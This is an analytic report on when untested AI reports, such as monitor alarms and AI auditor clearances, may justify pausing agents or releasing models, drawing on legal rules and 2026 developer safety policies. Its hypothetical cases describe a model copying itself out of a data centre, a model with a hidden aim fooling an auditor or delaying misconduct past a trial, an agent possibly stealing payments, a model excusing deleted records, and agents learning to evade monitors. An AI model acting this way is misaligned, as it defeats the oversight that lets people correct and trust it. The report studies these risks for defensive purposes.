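Some AI reports stay untested however hard people try. A release board may have to decide whether to release a new model even though a second audit and a debate have not settled whether it has a hidden aim. The board could follow one of three rules. Under *exclusion*, an untested report may open an inquiry but never settle one. Under *free weighing*, only the report's likelihood of being right matters. Under *counterbalanced reliance*, an untested report may be decisive if the overseer's checks are in proportion to how much depends on the report and how much harm a mistake would do.

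Exclusion is close to how American courts treat accusations from absent witnesses, and counterbalanced reliance adapts the European Court of Human Rights' approach. Free weighing comes from decision theory.

### Exclusion

The argument for exclusion has three premises:

1. A source can have a fault, such as a blind spot or a habit of deceiving people, that shows only when somebody questions or tests it effectively.
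2. If nobody has done so, the overseer can't tell whether the source has such a fault.
3. A serious decision should not depend on evidence whose faults would stay hidden.

The rule also has practical advantages. A board that badly wants to release its model can't talk itself into an exception, and a vendor that wants customers to act on its monitor's alarms has to let them test the monitor.

Ignoring a report still commits staff to a choice. Suppose a monitor reports that a model is copying itself out of a data centre. Staff have ten minutes to stop it, and can do so only by cutting the power, which would destroy a month of training. Exclusion requires them to leave the power on. Nobody has shown that this is safe either, so premise 3 can't be right as it stands.

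A defender of exclusion can reply that an inquiry may include pausing activity while people investigate, as when the finance director pauses the payments agent. That is reasonable, but the alarm is then decisive for the pause, so the defender has already accepted some reliance on an untested report. The reply doesn't work in the data centre, where staff have no harmless way to wait. The defender could add that such emergencies are rare and that the company should have installed a better switch. Even if both points are true, the staff still have only ten minutes to decide.

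### Free weighing

The argument for free weighing starts from the premise that the best choice is the one that turns out best on average, given what the overseer knows. A report can change that choice only by changing how probable the overseer thinks each outcome is. If nobody has questioned the source, the report deserves less confidence. The overseer can allow for this by changing those probabilities less, so untested reports need no special rule.

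This is easy to apply to the data centre case. If an escape would be 50 times as bad as losing the training run, staff should cut the power whenever the chance of an escape is above about 2 per cent.

But free weighing is only as reliable as the probabilities people put into it, and the weaker the evidence, the more discretion they have in choosing them. The release decision depends on the chance that a bad model would be certain to get past the auditor, which no test measures directly. With the figures used earlier, the board should release the model if that chance is 10 per cent and hold it back if it is 30 per cent. A board under commercial pressure can sincerely settle on 10 per cent because nobody can prove it wrong.

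Defenders of free weighing can answer that this objection is about biased estimates. A careful weigher would order tests that might change the decision and would count deleted logs against the vendor that deleted them. An ideal overseer would do this, and would end up ordering most of the checks below. But an organisation adopts a rule partly to protect itself from its own wish for a particular answer, and an instruction to estimate honestly gives it little protection.

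### Counterbalanced reliance

The case for the middle rule takes something from each of the other two:

1. Refusing to act on a report can be more dangerous than acting on it.
2. Overseers can't reliably estimate the accuracy of an untested source, especially when they want a particular answer.
3. Some checks expose or limit the errors that questioning would have caught, and outsiders can see whether the overseer has carried them out.
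4. An undetected error does more damage when more depends on the report and when the result is harder to undo.

So an untested report may be decisive, but only with checks that become more demanding as its importance and the stakes increase.

The most serious objection is that "match" could mean almost anything. In *Schatschaschwili*, judges with no stake in the result agreed on every principle but disagreed about whether the safeguards were enough. AI companies' own policies attract the same complaint. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called flexibility the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, and said the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on.

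The best reply is to settle as much as possible before any report arrives. For example, a company could adopt this scale:

| Effect of acting on the report | Checks needed first |
|---|---|
| Easy to undo within days, such as pausing an agent | Preserved logs and a date for review |
| Costly but recoverable, such as scrapping an agent | Also known test cases, a different kind of source, someone to contest the report, and written reasons |
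| Possibly disastrous and impossible to undo, such as widely releasing a dangerous model | All of these, with no release if no different kind of source supports it |

In an emergency, staff could postpone any check that they couldn't have done in advance, except for cases in the last row. The data centre is in the middle row, so staff could cut the power based on a monitor's report alone if they had already tested the monitor on known cases.

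This scale is new to this report, and people could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. Somebody still has to judge which row applies, but it is much harder to misdescribe a wide release as easy to undo than to persuade oneself that the checks were "sufficient". The last row comes close to exclusion, because a clearance alone can't justify a dangerous release.

### The seven checks

Each check makes up for a particular failure, so an overseer should choose checks based on what might be wrong with the report rather than on how many are easy to do.

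| Check | What could otherwise go wrong | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved logs and model versions | Nobody can question or rerun the source later | Law on disclosure, and AI developers' practice |
| Known test cases mixed into live work | The source's error rate in actual use is unknown or has changed | AI research and security screening |
| Corroboration from a different kind of source | All the evidence contains the same mistake or deception | Law and missile warning |
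| Someone assigned to contest the report | Nobody involved has a reason to find fault | Law and research on AI debate |
| Reversible action first | A mistake does lasting damage before anyone notices | Decision theory and AI developers' practice |
| Written reasons, including what the decision would have been without the report | The overseer relies on the report without admitting it | Law, but asking colleagues who haven't seen the report is new here |
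| A date for review | A decision stays in force after the evidence has changed | AI developers' policies, but a date for every decisive report is new here |

Pairing each check with a failure and scaling the set to the stakes is also this report's own synthesis. No experiment has compared organisations that use all seven checks with organisations that don't.

Developers already use several of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The Chinese journalist 卜 writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI must store the records of agents in training, evaluation and internal use in a form that nobody can alter. A finance director could ask the same of a monitor's vendor, since records are inexpensive to keep and nobody can create them afterwards.

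To test a new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. Replaying real incidents avoids unrealistic test cases, but it covers only misconduct that somebody had already noticed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic alongside recorded incidents. Auditing traffic that raised no alarm is the most useful addition because it can reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to simulate.

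OpenAI's September guidelines also require someone to object. As 卜 describes them, the team that wants to train a model writes an argument that the training is safe. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. This is much better than asking whether anyone has concerns. Still, the dissenter and the training team work for the same company, which may want to move quickly.

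Outsiders can contest a report too. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety group Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that a training mistake had not made its models' written reasoning less useful to monitors, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Such agreement is informative to the extent that the reviewer had enough access to find a mistake and was free to publish it.

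### Reports that come with grounds for attacking them

A person assigned to contest a report needs details to challenge. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems provide these details on request. A system would explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it chose its sources and how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence. It would also state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

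The last requirement would help the finance director most. Suppose the payments monitor's alarm includes the statement "This is wrong if the supplier confirmed the new account by telephone." The director can then check the alarm by calling the supplier, without having to trust the monitor's reasoning. If the alarm said only "The agent's overall pattern is suspicious," the director would have nothing to check.

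Marchal and colleagues want explanations that faithfully describe how the system reached its answer, but acknowledge that current written reasoning can be a plausible justification for an answer the system had already reached. Until that changes, an overseer should treat the explanation as a set of leads to check. A monitor could also choose conditions that are easy to satisfy and omit the one that matters, so the person contesting the report should add some of their own.

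It is harder to see what the AI auditor could offer when it clears a model. It could honestly say, "This is wrong if the model has a hidden aim that my tests don't trigger," but that doesn't suggest where to look for one.

### The payments alarm

All three rules support much the same action that evening, if a pause counts as part of an inquiry. Under free weighing, an 8 per cent chance of theft is high enough to justify a pause but far too low to justify scrapping the agent. Under counterbalanced reliance, the pause needs few checks because the company can undo it the next day.

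The director should therefore pause the agent, or limit it to suppliers it has paid before, and save the log, the monitor's instructions and the exact version of the model. Staff should then ask the bank for its records and rerun the monitor on an altered log, while a colleague tries to show that the payments are legitimate. The director should set a time to review the decision, such as noon the next day. If the money reached the supplier, the agent can resume normal work. If it reached a stranger's account, the bank's records can support a longer shutdown without relying on the alarm, though whether the agent acted deliberately is a separate question.

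The three rules tend to lead to the same decision when waiting does little harm, and here even a much stronger alarm wouldn't make them differ by much. Suppose a second monitor with independent errors raised the chance of theft to 99 per cent. A free weigher could justify scrapping the agent at once but would gain almost nothing by it, because a paused agent can't pay anyone and the bank will reply tomorrow.

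The three rules differ if the alarm names an accounts clerk. Exclusion and counterbalanced reliance both rule out firing the clerk based on the monitor's report alone, and the person contesting the report should hear the clerk's side. Free weighing requires hearing the clerk only if that would improve the estimate, or if the overseer counts unfairness as a harm.

### The release clearance

The rules differ most clearly in this case, where every other test of the new model was inconclusive and the AI auditor's clearance is therefore decisive. Under exclusion, the board holds the model back. Under free weighing, the decision depends on the board's estimate of how likely a bad model would be to fool the auditor. Under counterbalanced reliance, the board has to find evidence from a different kind of source before any wide release.

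A limited trial can provide one and is also the reversible step. Suppose a bad model would act on its hidden aim in one session in 10,000. A trial of 30,000 sessions has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such session, though staff would also have to notice it. If the model would act only once in 10 million sessions, that chance falls to 0.3 per cent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's release policy, similarly argues that a model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none happens in testing.

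The trial is therefore good evidence against frequent misconduct but almost no evidence against misconduct that the model delays until after the trial. If the model could do only modest harm and the company can withdraw it, a successful trial and the clearance may together justify a gradual release. If a single action could be catastrophic, the board should hold the model back or remove the access that would make such an action possible. Publishing the model's weights is irreversible, so it needs the strongest evidence.

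This will sometimes keep a harmless model from the public, perhaps for a long time, which is a real drawback. A free weigher will object that the board is ignoring its own best estimate. The strength of that objection depends on how reliable the estimate is. If researchers find a way to measure how often models with real hidden aims fool auditors, the board should rely on its estimate more, and the gap between the two rules will narrow.

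### The excuse

The rules agree again in the case of the model that deleted records. Under exclusion, its claim that it misread the instruction can't settle anything. Under free weighing, the claim has no effect, because a model that deleted the records on purpose could give the same excuse just as often.

Under counterbalanced reliance, the excuse still carries no weight, because saving it in a tamper-proof log or assigning someone to contest it can't add information to a report that has none. The panel should instead rerun the task with a reworded instruction and decide based on the result. If the deletions stop, the model can go back to work, starting with data that the company has backed up.

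When nobody can restore the model, the panel has no good evidence either way. It should choose the safer of its options, most likely harmless tasks with a date for review, and record that the excuse played no part in the decision.

### Why a pause needs less evidence than a release

Of two equally strong reports, one can justify a pause while the other fails to justify a release. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the payments agent is stealing, and a crude monitor raises an alarm that is five times as likely if the agent is stealing as if it is not. The chance rises to 4.8 per cent, above the director's threshold of about 2 per cent for a pause.

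Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the new model has a hidden aim, and it is cleared by a crude auditor that is five times as likely to clear a model without a hidden aim as one with it. The risk falls to 2.2 per cent, so if the board's threshold is also about 2 per cent, it should still hold the model back. The clearance had to remove nearly all of a substantial doubt, which is harder than raising a small one, as the alarm did. If the board had started from a risk of 1 per cent, it could have released the model without any clearance, so the report would not have been decisive.

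The company will also learn of a needless pause within a day, from the bank's reply, but it may learn of a mistaken release only from the harm that follows.

### What AI developers' policies required in 2026

Developers' rules for stopping a model reflect part of this difference. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a multi-stage monitoring system. Detectors read a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass possible problems to increasingly powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

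So an untested AI report can be decisive for a pause, and the people who want to continue have to disprove it. According to 卜, the September guidelines went further by automatically pausing a training run if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. For long sessions inside the company, though, OpenAI described a monitor that pauses the session and alerts the user, who may resume it if the alarm was false. This is quick and takes little effort, but the user presumably wants the task finished, so having someone else approve resuming after a serious alarm would be safer.

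Release policies are much less definite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, forbids the company to release a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, with a commitment to reassess if new evidence emerges. According to the critique of the framework, OpenAI doesn't say how much assurance would be enough, and behavioural tests can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would develop the framework further.

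OpenAI's September guidelines concern training rather than release, but they aim for a more demanding form of argument, the *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case would at least show the release board which steps of the argument depend on an AI auditor's report.

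Anthropic's original policy was firmer than its current one. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies mainly on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Staff look for weaknesses in each report, and then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the report's assessment is adequate.

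One recommendation in Anthropic's policy also applies directly to the release clearance. Once AI systems can do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be good at deception, the policy recommends "very high evidentiary standards" and careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. This is the right worry, but the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

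Its rules on outside reviewers are more concrete. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't get all their income from it and similar companies. But the policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances, such as when a report on highly capable models leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. It also doesn't yet require reviewers to finish before the company's board considers the report.

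Law has not filled the gap. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them decide how much evidence a release needs. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit that law and the EU's code of practice.

These policies are therefore fairly precise about when staff should stop, but only general about when they may release a model. This is partly excusable because Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will matter. But even without knowing which tests will exist next year, a developer can promise to hold a dangerous model back by default, or never to release one when the only substantial evidence for doing so is an AI system's clearance.

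### When there are only seconds, or little money

A company can decide beforehand which alarms will trigger an automatic response, since it can't convene a panel when it has seconds to act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers safeguards from training to release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI cuts training environments off from the internet and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached it anyway. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

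Before switching on an automatic response, people can test the monitor, contest the rule and write down the reasons for it. After it acts, they can seek corroboration and review what happened. These checks work for a pause, but not for an automatic act that nobody can undo, because the later checks would come too late. Clearances seldom raise this problem, since a board can nearly always wait another week to release a model.

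Checks also cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the models it monitors, and says that tighter security has caused its research great cost and delay. A small company can't copy all of that and mostly doesn't need to. It can skip checks that couldn't change its decision. After the payments alarm, restarting the agent without checking would cost about 4 units on average, which is 8 per cent of the 50 units that a missed theft costs. Waiting a day for bank records that settle the matter costs 1 unit in late fees, so the wait is well worth it.

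### When the checks are AI reports too

If an AI investigator confirms a monitor's alarm, somebody has to check the investigator. Marchal and colleagues suggest that a third AI system might settle a conflict between two others, with its reasoning logged for audit. The log would help, but somebody would still have to check the third system. Liu, Li and colleagues object in *Position* (2026) that when AI systems evaluate AI systems, nothing outside them establishes what is true. An error from training can reappear in every answer.

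They propose having AI systems write out their working assumptions as "Knowledge Objects", each with a claim, its evidence and its limits. People would inspect each one once, and later users could see who had approved it. For the payments monitor, one entry might be "a new account without a telephone confirmation is suspicious". An accountant could correct that rule, but this wouldn't prove that the monitor follows it.

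The regress stops wherever a check depends on something other than an AI report, such as a bank record, a telephone call or a test case whose answer people already know. People can check a sample rather than every case. If they investigate a random 300 of the alarms that an AI investigator dismissed and find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its dismissals are wrong. But they must be able to find the right answer in each case. Accountants can do that for payments, but nobody can yet do it for a model's hidden aims, so the regress remains a serious objection to releasing a dangerous model on the basis of AI evidence.

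### When sources learn the rule

Once people know which checks a company uses, vendors and models can adapt to them. A vendor may tune its monitor to the known test cases. An agent may learn to avoid whatever triggers an alarm, particularly if developers train it on the monitor's verdicts. OpenAI lists as a separate problem how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade.

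The company can publish the rule and keep the details secret. The payments vendor may know that staff will plant false invoices, but not when or what kind, and staff should replace the planted invoices regularly. Developers should keep some checks out of training, so that a model never gets a reward for passing them. Corroboration should come from records the agent can't write. None of these measures is certain to work against a capable model, which is one more reason to give clearances less weight than alarms.

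Outsiders can also exploit the rule. If every alarm stops all payments, a supplier in a dispute with the company could send odd invoices to trigger an alarm. The finance director should make the automatic pause as narrow as the alarm allows, for instance by stopping only payments to that supplier.
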